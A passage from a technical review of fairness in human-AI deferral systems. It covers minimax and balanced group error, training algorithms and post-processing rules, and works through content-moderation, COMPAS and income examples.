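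All three objectives use log-loss, which can rank systems differently from the error rate. Suppose that three quarters of posts are violations, and that 15 of 20 moderators vote "violation" on every violating post and 5 of 20 on every harmless one. All the moderators must have the same weight, and the classifier has none. With a weight of 0.05 each, the sums are 0.75 and 0.25, so every decision is right, and the average log-loss is 0.47. But the log-loss is lowest, at 0.25, when the weight is about 0.12. The sum on harmless posts is then 0.62, so the platform removes all of them, and its error is 25%. The larger weight lowers the average log-loss because it increases confidence on the violations, even though the committee already catches every one. Similarly, a system with the lowest worst-group log-loss may not have the lowest worst-group error.

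### The experiments with 20 simulated experts and 170 crowdworkers

Keswani and colleagues also ran a test with real people on 1,471 of the Twitter posts. The table gives accuracy for this test and the earlier one with simulated experts.

| | Simulated experts, all posts | Crowdworkers, all posts | Crowdworkers, African-American English | Crowdworkers, other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89% | 78% | 80% | 76% |
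| Plain | 92% | 85% | 83% | 87% |
| Balanced | 94% | 84% | 81% | 87% |
| Minimax | 98% | 85% | 83% | 87% |

Fifteen of the 20 simulated experts were less accurate on African-American English and five were less accurate on the other posts.

With these experts, minimax training beat plain training by six points, which, as noted earlier, means that plain training missed the best solution. No system of the same kind can have a lower plain loss on the training data than a fully optimised plain version, so the six points must have come from at least one of three sources:

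- optimisation: plain training stopped before it reached its lowest loss;
- the surrogate: the plain version had the lower log-loss but made more mistakes;
- generalisation: the plain version did better on the training posts but worse on new ones.

Optimisation is a likely cause. The loss is convex in the classifier and in the deferral system separately, but not in both together, because it multiplies the classifier's output by the weight the deferral system gives it. Poor local solutions therefore can't be ruled out, although Keswani and colleagues describe the loss as convex in the classifier and the deferral system. They also used neural networks, which make the problem harder, and trained them for 100 steps on batches of 200 posts, about one pass through the training data.

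A rough calculation also suggests that plain training fell well short of the accuracy it could have reached. As the paper describes the simulation, an expert is right 80% of the time on average in the favoured dialect and 70% in the other, independently of the other experts. A majority vote of all 20 experts would be right on about 99% of posts. Giving each expert a weight of 0.05 and the classifier none would have reproduced that vote, but the plain version reached only 92%. Comparing each version's log-loss and error on the training posts would show which explanation is right. If the minimax version also had the lower plain log-loss there, the plain version's optimisation failed.

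The minimax version looks more useful with small committees. With five members it still reached 98%, while an unweighted vote of five random experts would be right about 90% of the time under the same description. But the classifier held only about 5% of the weight and was included in about a quarter of these committees, so people largely determined the decisions. On the moderation platform, by contrast, people see only 10% of group A's posts and 25% of group B's.

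In the second experiment, 170 crowdworkers each labelled at least 50 posts, so that about ten people judged each post. Their accuracy ranged from 38% to 98% and averaged 77%. Deferral with plain training reduced the error on the worse-off dialect to 17%, from 24% with the classifier alone. The fairness objectives brought no further improvement. Minimax training gave the same accuracies as plain training, and balanced training gave slightly lower accuracy on African-American English, though the difference is within the margin of error.

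There was less bias to correct than in the simulation. The workers averaged 76% accuracy on African-American English and 78% on other posts, though 75 workers did better on African-American English, compared with 92 who did better on the other posts. The system also had few decisions per person to learn each one's strengths from. Smaller committees matched the classifier alone only when they had about 60 members. A simple majority vote of the people who labelled each post was right about 87% of the time, slightly more often than any of the trained versions.

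Another possible reason is that the objectives often agree. If the platform can consult anyone and can tell from the post which moderators are likely to be right, choosing the best decision-maker for each post minimises every group's error at once, so giving group B more weight changes nothing. The weights matter when the groups compete for limited resources, such as moderators' time or the capacity of a simple model.

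The accuracies in both experiments are mainly of historical interest, because the classifiers were small networks, far weaker than those available in 2026. The crowdworker result is still a useful warning that a fairness objective that works well on experts with built-in biases may make no difference with real experts.

### An exact method with an equal-error constraint

Mozannar and colleagues avoid the surrogate problem by minimising the number of training mistakes directly. They restrict the classifier and the deferral rule to linear functions and write the task as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can find the program's true optimum given enough time.

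For each training case i, let r_i be 1 if the system defers and 0 otherwise, let t_i be 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let h_i be 1 if the human is wrong and 0 otherwise. The system's number of mistakes is then (1 − r_i) × t_i + r_i × h_i. The first term multiplies two variables, which makes the problem harder, so a new variable φ_i replaces it and must be at least 0 and at least t_i − r_i. Minimising the total of φ_i + r_i × h_i pushes each φ_i down to its lowest permitted value, which equals the product it replaced.

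The exact method is slow on large datasets, and this is hard to avoid. Even when some linear classifier and linear deferral rule together make no mistakes, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error clearly below 50%, unless NP = RP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. On artificial data with 1,000 cases, where the best possible error was 7.5%, the exact method had a test error of 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method.

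A designer can add any linear constraint to the program. For fairness, Mozannar and colleagues require the average of φ_i + r_i × h_i to be the same in both groups. This constraint is meant to enforce equal error, but as written it produces minimax error. The variable φ_i has a lower limit but no upper limit, so the solver can satisfy the constraint by raising φ_i in the group with the lower error rate, even though the system makes no more real mistakes there. The shared average can't fall below the worst group's real error, and the solver minimizes that average, so the result is the system with the lowest worst-group error.

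For example, among the four policies, P3 makes 760 mistakes in group A and 200 in group B. The solver could raise φ in group A by 40 in total, so that both groups appear to have a 10% error rate and the counted total is 1,000 mistakes. P4, the only policy with equal errors, makes 1,200, so the solver would select P3. This is a better outcome than the one the constraint was designed to produce, but once group A's error is below group B's, reducing it further no longer improves the solver's objective.

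Upper limits on φ_i and t_i would enforce real equality, but exact equality can be almost impossible in a finite sample. With 1,001 training cases in one group and 500 in the other, the two error rates can match only if the system gets every case right or every case wrong, so a usable constraint has to allow a small gap. The main experiments measure accuracy and how often the system defers, but do not test the fairness constraint.

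### Group error in recent multi-expert methods

Research on deferral has since moved towards systems with many experts, mostly without measuring group error. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) examine how the usual training losses behave as the number of experts grows. Their findings are relevant to fairness, but they mention unequal subgroup errors only as a risk. They tested their own method only on standard image and tabular benchmarks without protected groups.

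The standard loss treats the possible labels and the experts as a single list of options, and rewards the correct label and every expert who is right. A post therefore counts once for its label and once more for each expert who judges it correctly, so it has seven times the influence on training if six of eight moderators are right about it, but only twice the influence if one specialist is right. This can undo the weights that produce balanced error. In the example queue, those weights are 0.625 for a post from group A and 2.5 for a post from group B, which is four times as much. If six moderators typically judge group A's posts correctly and only one judges group B's correctly, the effective weights are 0.625 × 7 ≈ 4.4 and 2.5 × 2 = 5, which are almost equal.

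A newer loss rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who are right. This removes the multiplication, but training then lowers the scores of the other experts who were right. An expert who starts slightly ahead tends to stay ahead, and the system may learn to ignore a specialist in a rare dialect. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's chance of being right separately, then choose the expert or classifier with the highest estimate. In their comparison, only this method both remained stable as they added experts and kept using rare specialists. It might therefore keep using a specialist in group B's dialect, but nobody has shown that this would lower group B's error.

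In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) train only the deferral rule, for a single expert and an already trained classifier. They likewise do not explicitly constrain any fairness measure.

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Zhang and colleagues point out that benchmarks for human–AI cooperation have not evaluated fairness, while fairness benchmarks in medical imaging have left out deferral. Their benchmark measures accuracy, equity between subgroups and the clinicians' workload together. Their system has one classifier for each patient subgroup and a gating model that sets the weight given to each classifier and the clinician. It learns from images labelled by several annotators and needs the patient's group only during training. They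 report better trade-offs between the three measures than methods that deal with fairness and cooperation separately.

Zhang and colleagues' training loss gives more weight to difficult images and to any subgroup whose losses are distributed differently from those of the whole batch. This makes it neither balanced nor minimax, since a subgroup receives extra weight whether it does much worse or much better than average. If most patients in a batch belong to a badly served group, the formula could give the extra weight to a well-served minority.

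## Computing a minimax solution

Ordinary training software can minimise a weighted sum of group errors if the designer gives some cases more weight than others. It can't minimise the largest group error this way, because the group with the largest error may change as the model does. Diana and colleagues therefore train many models in sequence and adjust the group weights after each one.

### A game between a learner and a regulator

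They present the method as a game between a learner, who picks the model, and a regulator, who sets a weight λ_g for each group g. The starting weights are the groups' shares of the cases. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error, which is the sum over groups of λ_g × e_g.
2. The regulator multiplies each λ_g by exp(η × e_g), where e_g is the group's error under that model and η is a step size.

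The second step raises the relative weight of groups with high error. The output is a randomised rule that picks one of the models from all the rounds with equal probability. Martinez and colleagues had already alternated between training and reweighting in a similar way, but did not prove that the process converges.

The first step is ordinary training in which each case in group g has weight λ_g / n_g, so any training method that accepts case weights works. Groups can overlap, so a post by an older woman who writes in a dialect gets the sum of the weights for her age, gender and dialect groups.

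The weights are never negative, which is a practical advantage over similar methods for equal error. Those methods sometimes need negative weights, which reward the model for mistakes in the better-off group. Negative weights can make a loss non-convex, so a solver that always moves downhill may not reach the lowest point. Even with a type of classifier that can handle negative weights, the equal-error method gave every race and sex group in the COMPAS data an error of 38% to 39%, while the highest group error under the minimax rule was about 32.5%.

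### The three efficient policies by hand

Suppose the learner can choose only among P1, with errors of 5% for group A and 15% for group B; P2, with 7% and 11%; and P3, with 9.5% and 10%. As calculated earlier, P1 has the lowest weighted error when group B's weight is below 1/3, P2 when it is between 1/3 and 5/7 (about 0.71), and P3 when it is above 5/7.

With a step size of 10, each percentage point by which group B's error exceeds group A's multiplies the ratio of B's weight to A's by e^0.1, or about 1.105. The ratio starts at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The gap under P1 is 10 points, so the first round raises the ratio to 0.25 × e ≈ 0.68, which gives group B about 40% of the weight.

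| Round | Group B's share of the weight | Learner's choice | Error A | Error B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | P1 | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.40 | P2 | 7% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.50 | P2 | 7% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.60 | P2 | 7% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.69 | P2 | 7% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.77 | P3 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.78 | P3 | 9.5% | 10% |

From round 6 the learner always chooses P3, because group B still has the higher error and its weight keeps growing. After 100 rounds, the randomised rule uses P1 with probability 1%, P2 with 4% and P3 with 95%. Its errors are about 9.4% for group A and 10.1% for group B, close to the minimax error of 10%.

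Here the lottery is only a leftover from the early rounds, but a lottery can also lower the worst-group error. Suppose the platform adds the earlier policy with errors of 14% for group A and 9% for group B. The learner switches to it once group B has about 82% of the weight. Group A then has the higher error, so its weight rises until the learner returns to P3. In the long run the learner uses the new policy in one round out of eleven, and both groups have an error of 9.91%, which is lower than the worst-group error of any single policy. Diana and colleagues point out that, for this reason, minimax rules generally equalise at least the two highest group errors, though with three or more groups the others may be lower.

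### How many rounds the method needs

With K groups, ln K / (2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the highest group error within ε of the minimax error. To prove this, let m be the minimax error, with the weights in each round scaled to add up to 1.

- The minimax rule has an error of at most m in every group, so its weighted error is at most m in every round. The learner's model has the lowest weighted error, so it can't do worse than that.
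- Over T rounds, the regulator's updates guarantee that no group's average error exceeds the average weighted error by more than √(ln K / (2T)).
- No group's average error can therefore exceed m + √(ln K / (2T)). A group's average error over the rounds is also its error under the randomised rule, and setting the last term equal to ε gives the number of rounds.

For two groups and an accuracy ε of one percentage point, the formula gives 3,466 rounds, each of which trains a complete model. Going from two groups to twenty multiplies the number of rounds by only 4.3, to about 15,000, but halving ε quadruples it. Keswani and colleagues describe minimax fairness as more difficult and computationally demanding than balanced error, which requires solving only one weighted problem.

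The regulator also needs the right step size, which is √(8 ln K / T). The proof by Diana and colleagues prints it without the square root. For two groups and 3,466 rounds, that changes it from 0.04 to 0.0016, which is too small to be of any use on the three policies. Group B's share of the weight would rise from 0.20 to only 0.30 by the end, so the learner would choose P1 every time and group B's error would stay at 15%. With the square root it comes to about 10.5%. (Strictly, the bound assumes equal starting weights, and starting from the groups' sizes can require more rounds if the worst group is small.)

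The first step of the proof assumes that the learner solves every weighted problem exactly. This is realistic for linear regression with squared error, but no efficient method can minimise classification mistakes in general. Diana and colleagues therefore train classifiers on log-loss, so the guarantee covers the highest group log-loss instead of the highest group error. On a Portuguese bank's marketing data, the two measures gave trade-off curves of similar shape, so the substitution did little harm there. Diana and colleagues still call the method a "principled heuristic" for classification.

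The same proof also bounds the error when the solver is inexact. If each round's model has a weighted error at most ρ above the lowest possible, the highest group error is within ε + ρ of the minimax error. More rounds reduce ε but not ρ.

### The version with an error bound

The second algorithm minimises overall error while keeping every group's error at or below a bound γ. Here λ_g is an extra penalty that starts at zero. The learner minimises the sum of (p_g + λ_g) × e_g, where p_g is the group's share of the cases. The regulator then changes each penalty to

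**λ_g + η × (e_g − γ), or to 0 if that is negative**

The penalty rises while a group's error exceeds the bound and falls while it is below.

Suppose γ is 12%. With no penalty, the learner chooses P1, which puts group B's error 3 points over the bound, so the group's penalty rises. Once the penalty passes 0.2, the learner switches to P2, which puts the error 1 point under the bound, and the penalty falls a third as fast as it rose. Over time, the learner therefore uses P1 in a quarter of the rounds and P2 in the rest. Group B's error is then exactly 12%, group A's is 6.5%, and overall error is 7.6%. Without a lottery between the two, the platform would have to use P2 every time, and overall error would be 7.8%.

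To choose the bound γ, Diana and colleagues first run the minimax algorithm, which finds the lowest value that any rule can meet. The largest value worth considering is the highest group error of the ordinary model. They can also cap false positive rates by applying the penalty only to a group's truly negative cases.

The proven number of rounds for this version is (1/ε² + 2K)² / (4ε²), which is about 250 billion for two groups and an accuracy of one percentage point. The guarantee shows that the method converges, but the number is too large to help plan a real run.

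As explained earlier, setting γ to the minimax error also determines which of several minimax rules to use. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) notes that most other methods don't specify this. The lexicographic approach minimises the highest group error, then the second highest among the rules that remain, and so on. Han and colleagues prove that their own criterion, relative improvement, has only one optimal model if every group's loss is strictly convex.

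### Adding a deferral rule

The proof does not require the learner to train a single classifier. On the moderation platform, the learner would choose a classifier and a deferral rule together in each round, and e_g would be the combined system's error in group g. The weighted problem becomes a weighted deferral problem, where each mistake in group g has weight λ_g / n_g, whether the classifier or a moderator made it.

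Exact solutions to deferral problems are hard to find, even with linear models. The platform could add the weights to Mozannar and colleagues' exact program, because the weights only multiply terms in its objective, but it would have to run this slow program thousands of times. Gradient training on a joint deferral loss is faster but may stop at a poor solution. If it stops 3 points above the lowest weighted error in each round, the worst group's error may also end up 3 points too high, however many rounds the platform runs.

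The problem is much easier if the classifier is already trained, the platform knows each post's group, and it can estimate how likely the classifier and the moderator are to be wrong. If moderators' time is the only limit, the learner can rank posts by how much a moderator would reduce the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the post's weight. When both groups have equal weight, one post from group B counts as much as four from group A. A post from group B on which a moderator reduces the chance of a mistake by 8 percentage points then ranks above a post from group A with a reduction of 20 points. The order would be reversed if the platform minimised overall error.

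### When minimax narrows the gap between two groups

Keswani and colleagues state a theorem about their committees that seems to make minimax attractive to egalitarians too. According to the theorem, when there are two groups, the gap between their losses is never larger under the minimax system than under the plain system, which minimises overall loss. The proof in their appendix needs a condition that is missing from the theorem.

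Under the minimax system, the group with the higher loss has loss a and the other group has loss b, so a ≥ b. Under the plain system, the same groups have losses a° and b°, respectively. The first group's share of the cases is β.

If the first group also has the higher loss under the plain system, minimax can't raise that loss, so a ≤ a°. The plain system has the lowest overall loss, so the other group's loss can't also fall, and b ≥ b°. The gap therefore narrows or stays the same.

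Now suppose that the other group has the higher loss under the plain system. Minimax ensures that a ≤ b°, and the proof still has to show that b ≥ a°. Because the plain system minimises overall loss,

**β × a + (1 − β) × b ≥ β × a° + (1 − β) × b° ≥ β × a° + (1 − β) × a**

and rearranging gives

**(1 − β) × b ≥ β × a° + (1 − 2β) × a**

The proof then replaces a on the right with the smaller number b, which leads to b ≥ a°. But this replacement is valid only if 1 − 2β is not negative, so the group that is worst off under minimax can make up at most half of the cases.

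The theorem can fail without that condition. Suppose one group supplies 20% of the cases and the other 80%, and only two policies are available. The figures can be losses or errors.

| | Smaller group (20%) | Larger group (80%) | Overall | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 30 | 20 | 22.0 | 30 | 10 |
| Second policy | 5 | 29 | 24.2 | 29 | 24 |
| First with probability 71%, second with 29% | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 0 |

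The plain system uses the first policy and the minimax system uses the second, so minimax lowers the highest figure by one point but widens the gap from 10 points to 24. If the platform can choose randomly between the two policies, the minimax rule is the mixture in the last row, and the gap disappears.

Mixing makes the theorem true for groups of any size. Suppose the worst-off group differs between the plain system and the minimax system, and the minimax system still has a gap. Using the plain system for a small share of decisions would lower the loss of the group that the minimax system serves worse, while the other group's loss would remain below it. The highest loss would then fall, which is impossible because the minimax system already minimizes it. A single model also works if the loss is convex and the designer can average the models. The committee's loss is not convex in the classifier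 and the deferral system together, so the theorem doesn't cover every committee of this kind. Mixing or convexity is also needed for the earlier statement that, with two groups, the efficient rule with the smallest gap is the minimax rule.

With three groups, minimax can widen the gap in error rates even when rules can be mixed. In the earlier three-group example, the gap was 4 points under the minimax rule and 2.5 under the other rule. If the groups make up 5%, 10% and 85% of cases, the other rule also has the lower overall error, so choosing minimax instead widens the gap. Any mixture of the two would raise the highest error above 10%.

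### Deciding by lot

A randomised rule may treat two identical posts differently. Under the mixture in the table, the platform might remove someone's harmless post only because the draw picked one policy over the other, and many people would find that hard to accept as a reason. The platform could instead draw a policy once a day, so that identical posts received the same treatment on the same day. But then one group would fare clearly worse every day, with figures of 30 and 20 on most days and 5 and 29 on the others.

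The best defence of the lottery is that a fixed policy is also partly arbitrary. If two policies make mistakes about different people, always using one of them puts all its mistakes on the same people, while a lottery spreads the risk. This argument is reasonable for moderation, where most users post many times, but weaker for bail, where a defendant gets only one draw and may spend months in jail after losing it.

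There is also no general, efficient way to convert the lottery into a fixed rule. In *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024) prove that removing the randomness from predictors that must work well on several populations at once is computationally hard, even when ordinary training is easy. They also identify a structural condition under which an efficient conversion exists. Keeping only the final round's model is risky, because in the example with the added policy, that model might be the one with an error of 14% for group A.

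*Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) notes that if the loss and the set of models are both convex, a designer can solve the minimax problem by finding the right group weights. Log-loss is convex in the predicted probability, so averaging the probabilities from all the rounds gives every group a log-loss no higher than the lottery's. However, the average must be among the models the designer is willing to use, and turning the averaged probabilities into yes-or-no decisions may still raise a group's error.

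Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026), in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*, present a solver that produces a single model directly. They prove convergence for the last model the solver reaches, whereas most earlier guarantees cover only an average over rounds. In each round, the solver takes a trial step for both players, finds the best direction from there, and applies it from the original position. This look-ahead keeps the players from circling endlessly, which simultaneous updates can cause. The solver also sets its own step size, so the designer doesn't need to know beforehand how sharply the loss can change.

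Shen and Kılınç-Karzan tested the solver on artificial data with 10 and 20 groups of 200 cases each. It reached a very precise solution in about 10,000 steps, which took 4 to 5 seconds, while most competing methods failed because their numbers grew too large for the computer. Each step is a single gradient step, which takes far less computation than one of the complete trainings that Diana and colleagues count. But the guarantee requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover neural networks or joint deferral losses. The test measured how close the solver came to the optimum on the training data, but not group errors on new cases.

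### Small groups and memorised training data

The algorithms control errors on the training cases, and Diana and colleagues bound how far a group's error on new cases can differ. For group i with n_i training cases, the difference is, with high probability, at most of the order of

**√((log(1/δ) + d × log n_i) / n_i)**

where δ is the chance that the bound fails and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of models is. The number of cases that matters is the group's own, so the smallest group has the weakest guarantee. If d is large, the bound is about 1.8 times as wide for group B's 2,000 posts as for group A's 8,000, and about 3.7 times as wide for the regional dialect with 400 posts. A heavy weight on a small group makes each of its posts more influential, but it adds no new information about the group.

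Training one model for all groups can help a little here. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* points out that plentiful data from related groups can then partly make up for a small sample, which isn't possible when each group has its own model.

With enough data, the bound holds well in practice. On records of internet connections, Diana and colleagues found a highest group error of 0.22% in training and 0.29% on new cases. The group with the highest error differed between the two, so a designer can't assume that the group with the most weight in training will also have the highest error in use.

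A different problem arises when a very flexible model memorises its training cases, because every group's training error is then zero. The regulator multiplies every weight by exp(0) = 1, so the weights never change, however unequal the errors on new posts are. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) show the same failure with a method from the Fairlearn toolkit that equalises true positive rates. A decision tree trained on census data had no gap in training but a gap of 8.8 points on new cases. With a boosted-tree model of heart attack patients, the gap on new cases was 11.8 points.

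OxonFair, their own toolkit, avoids this by choosing its decision thresholds on held-out cases that the model did not see in training. Its gaps in the same two tests were 1.1 and 2.9 points. A regulator in the minimax game could also measure group errors on held-out cases, but the convergence proof would then not apply, because the learner would still be minimising errors on the training cases.

### When ordinary training is already minimax

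Flexible models may not need a minimax algorithm at all. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove that ordinary training, which minimises overall loss, also gives the lowest possible worst-group loss on the training data under two conditions:

- the features reveal which group a case belongs to;
- the set of models is rich enough to use one model for one group and another model for the rest.

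To see why, suppose the ordinary model were not the best available for group B. The designer could use a better model for group B's cases and keep the ordinary model for the rest. The combined model would still be one of the available models, and its overall loss would be lower, so the ordinary model could not have had the lowest overall loss. The ordinary model therefore already gives every group its lowest possible loss.

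Singh and colleagues compared ordinary training with Diana and colleagues' minimax algorithm on 36 datasets, using five kinds of model and including the group as a feature. On new cases, minimax training raised the worst-off group's accuracy by no more than a percentage point on average. This held for all five, even logistic regression, which doesn't meet the second condition. With neural networks, minimax training sometimes did much worse than ordinary training, probably because the repeated retraining ended in poor solutions.

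The evidence from training data was less clear for simple models. It did not establish that ordinary training matched minimax for logistic regression, measured by log-loss, or for decision trees only two levels deep, measured by accuracy, so minimax may have helped in those cases. But a designer with a flexible classifier should try ordinary training first.

The two methods differ when the groups depend on the true label, which cannot be read from any feature. Delaney and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model to predict income and divided the people into four groups by sex and true income class. The worst accuracy here is the lowest accuracy among these four groups.

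| | Worst accuracy, training | Worst accuracy, new cases | Overall accuracy, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3% | 59.6% | 86.6% |
| Minimax training | 85.2% | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| OxonFair | – | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Minimax training raised the worst group's accuracy on new cases by 18 points, but that accuracy was about 7 points lower than in training. OxonFair did slightly better on both measures on new cases. When groups are split by label in this way, minimax training minimises the highest false positive or false negative rate of either sex, so minimax methods are useful when a designer cares about those rates separately.

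*M²FGB* (2025) adapts gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small trees that each correct the previous ones, to improve the outcome for the worst-off group. It can use several fairness measures, provided each has a smooth substitute, and its results were competitive with those of other fairness methods. But boosted trees are among the flexible models to which the theorem applies, so such a solver has little left to improve if the measure is plain group error and the features reveal the group.

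A combined system can fail the second condition even when both its models are very flexible. If moderators' time is limited, a better deferral rule for group B may leave less time for group A's posts, so the designer can't replace group B's part of the system without affecting group A.

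## Adjusting a trained system to meet group limits

The minimax algorithm of Diana and colleagues trains a new model each time the group weights change. Post-processing avoids this retraining. The designer trains models once to estimate probabilities, then adjusts only the rule that turns those probabilities into decisions. Charusaie and Samadi developed such a method for combined systems. It can limit differences between groups, errors within a group and the number of cases sent to human experts. However, it depends on accurate estimates and often requires data on each person's group, which US law may not allow it to use.

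### Scores for three options

The platform can leave a post up, remove it or defer it to a moderator. To choose, it estimates three probabilities for each post:

- p, the probability that the post is a violation;
- q, the probability that the moderator would judge it correctly;
- m, the probability that the moderator would remove it.

Without group limits, each option's score is its chance of being right: 1 − p for leaving the post up, p for removing it and q for deferring it. The platform picks the option with the highest score, which is the ideal rule that Mozannar and Sontag described.

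A limit adds a penalty to the scores. For example, if the limit caps the share of posts that moderators receive, only deferral counts toward the cap, so the score for deferral falls from q to q − k, where k is the penalty. A higher penalty means fewer deferrals.

The proof that fixed weights are enough generalises a lemma by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson about choosing between two hypotheses. To detect as many real effects as possible at a given rate of false alarms, a test should compare how probable the data are under each hypothesis and raise the alarm when the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. Charusaie and Samadi extend this to any number of options and limits. The most accurate rules that meet the limits all have the same form. They adjust the options' scores using one weight for each limit that restricts them, keep the weights the same for every post, and choose the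 option with the highest adjusted score. The theorem requires that the limits aren't at the edge of what is achievable, and a rule may have to break ties at random.

### The rule for demographic parity

Demographic parity limits the difference between the groups' removal rates. Under P1, the platform removes 34% of group B's posts and 10.4% of group A's, so the price must discourage removals in group B and encourage them in group A. Let s be 1 divided by the group's share of the posts, with a minus sign for group A. Then s is 1/0.2 = 5 for group B and −1/0.8 = −1.25 for group A, and the scores are:

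- leave up: 1 − p
- remove: p − k × s
- defer: q − k × s × m

Among the posts it decides itself, the classifier therefore removes those with p above (1 + k × s) / 2. With a penalty of 0.02, this threshold is 55% for group B and 48.75% for group A.

The correction for deferral also includes m, because a deferred post adds to the group's removal rate only if the moderator removes it. Here are two posts from group B at the same price:

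| | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is a violation | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that the moderator is right | 65% | 65% |
| Chance that the moderator removes it | 90% | 40% |
| Score for leaving it up | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score for removing it | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score for deferring it | 0.56 | **0.61** |

The classifier removes the first post, but the second goes to the moderator, who is less likely than the classifier to be right about it and less likely to remove it. This assignment follows from demographic parity, which doesn't depend on whether decisions are correct. Under equality of opportunity, the corrections depend instead on the chance that a post is a violation and the chosen option would remove it.

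The system compares the deferral score with the classifier's adjusted scores, so the designer can't set the classifier's thresholds first and the deferral rule later. The same problem arose in the four-post example, where two fair parts formed an unfair system.

### Human budgets and lotteries

Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best rule under a human budget is NP-hard if the rule can't make random choices, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently. The difficulty comes from posts that look identical to the software, because a rule without randomness must treat them all alike.

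Suppose that three kinds of post make up 6%, 5% and 5% of the queue, and that moderators can take 10%. Deferring a post reduces the chance of a mistake by 30 percentage points for the largest kind and by 28 for the other two. If the platform starts with the largest reduction, it defers the 6% kind, has no room for either of the others, and lowers overall error by 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 points. Deferring the two smaller kinds instead would lower it by 2.8 points. The best choice is easy to find among three kinds, but with thousands the platform would face the knapsack problem of choosing which whole items to pack into a bag of limited size.

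Deferring some posts at random solves this problem. The platform defers all of the 6% kind and a random four-fifths of one 5% kind, which fills the budget exactly and lowers overall error by 2.92 points. In general, it can rank the kinds by how much deferral helps, defer them in that order, and choose at random only within the last kind the budget reaches. If hardly any posts look identical, the random choice affects very few of them.

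With a single limit, a computer can also find the right penalty in a few steps, because raising the penalty never increases the quantity that the limit restricts. For several limits, Charusaie and Samadi search through combinations of penalties, which becomes slow as the number of limits grows.

### Group error as a linear constraint

Charusaie and Samadi do not list a bound on group error among their limits, but it fits the same form. Suppose that the rule leaves a post up with probability a, removes it with probability b and defers it with probability c. Then

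**chance of a mistake = a × p + b × (1 − p) + c × (1 − q)**

Group g's error, e_g, is the average of this over the group's posts. Since p and q are fixed estimates, e_g is linear in the probabilities the designer chooses, so the limit e_g ≤ γ is a linear constraint. The closest limit in their list caps the error on cases with a particular true label, and the derivation is the same with a group in place of the label.

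The minimax error is the smallest γ for which some rule satisfies the bound for every group. If it lies between 0% and 15%, the platform can test the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the answer and repeat. Eight tests narrow the range to less than 0.1 percentage points, without retraining. A linear-programming solver can also treat γ as another unknown and minimise it directly. The theorem about prices doesn't apply at the minimax error itself, which is at the edge of what is achievable, so a platform that relies on prices should stop slightly above it.

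If the rule can use each post's group and moderators have unlimited time, every group already has its lowest possible error, so an error bound changes no decisions. The same is true of the group weights in training.

With a human budget, the bound does matter. Suppose that moderators can take only 1,000 of the 10,000 posts, which are of four kinds:

| | Posts | Classifier's error | Moderators' error |
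|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, hard | 1,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Group A, easy | 7,000 | 4% | 6% |
| Group B, hard | 1,000 | 36% | 16% |
| Group B, easy | 1,000 | 4% | 6% |

Deferring a hard post reduces the chance of a mistake by 32 percentage points in group A and 20 in group B, so without a bound, all the moderators' time goes to group A.

| Bound γ | Deferred from A | Deferred from B | Error A | Error B | Overall error |
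|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 4.5% | 20% | 7.6% |
| 15% | 500 | 500 | 6.5% | 15% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0 | 1,000 | 8.5% | 10% | 8.8% |

With a bound of 15%, a mistake in group B counts 1.6 times as much as one in group A. Since 1.6 × 20 = 32, the hard posts of the two groups tie for deferral, and a lottery defers half of each. For a post to qualify, deferral therefore has to reduce the chance of a mistake by 32 points in group A but only 20 in group B.

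No rule can meet a bound below 10%, because at 10% every post in group B already goes to whichever party is more accurate on it. If moderators could review 2,000 posts, they could judge all the hard ones, and the error rates would be 4.5% and 10% even without a bound.

### The COMPAS and income experiments

Charusaie and Samadi tested the method on COMPAS data on 7,214 criminal defendants. For 1,000 of them, people had read a description of the case and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. They limited the demographic-parity gap between white and non-white defendants. The method reached smaller gaps than two alternatives, Madras and colleagues' system with a demographic-parity penalty and an earlier deferral method with shifted scores. It was not necessarily more accurate when the size of the gap didn't matter.

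The human predictions were real, which is an advantage over the simulated ones that Madras and colleagues used, but there were few of them. Even a test on all 1,000 cases, split evenly between the groups, would measure a gap in positive predictions only to within about 6 percentage points.

The second experiment used 1.6 million rows of American Community Survey data to predict people's incomes. The data included no human decisions, so the experiment simulated an expert whose predictions were correct for 85% of white people and 60% of non-white people. The system accurately met its limits on equalised odds violations when applied to new data, and its accuracy rose as the limits were loosened.

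The simulation makes it easy to estimate experts' accuracy, which is the hardest quantity to estimate in practice. A real expert's accuracy depends on the case as well as the person's race, and may change with fatigue or experience. A platform would have to learn those patterns from perhaps a few hundred decisions per moderator. Neither experiment tested a bound on group error, so the minimax version has only mathematical support so far.

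### Post-processing or training

Post-processing takes much less computation when the designer wants to compare several limits. In the COMPAS comparison, Madras and colleagues' system needed a separate training run for each of 100 penalty strengths, whereas the post-processing method adapts to a new limit by changing only the multiplier that enforces it.

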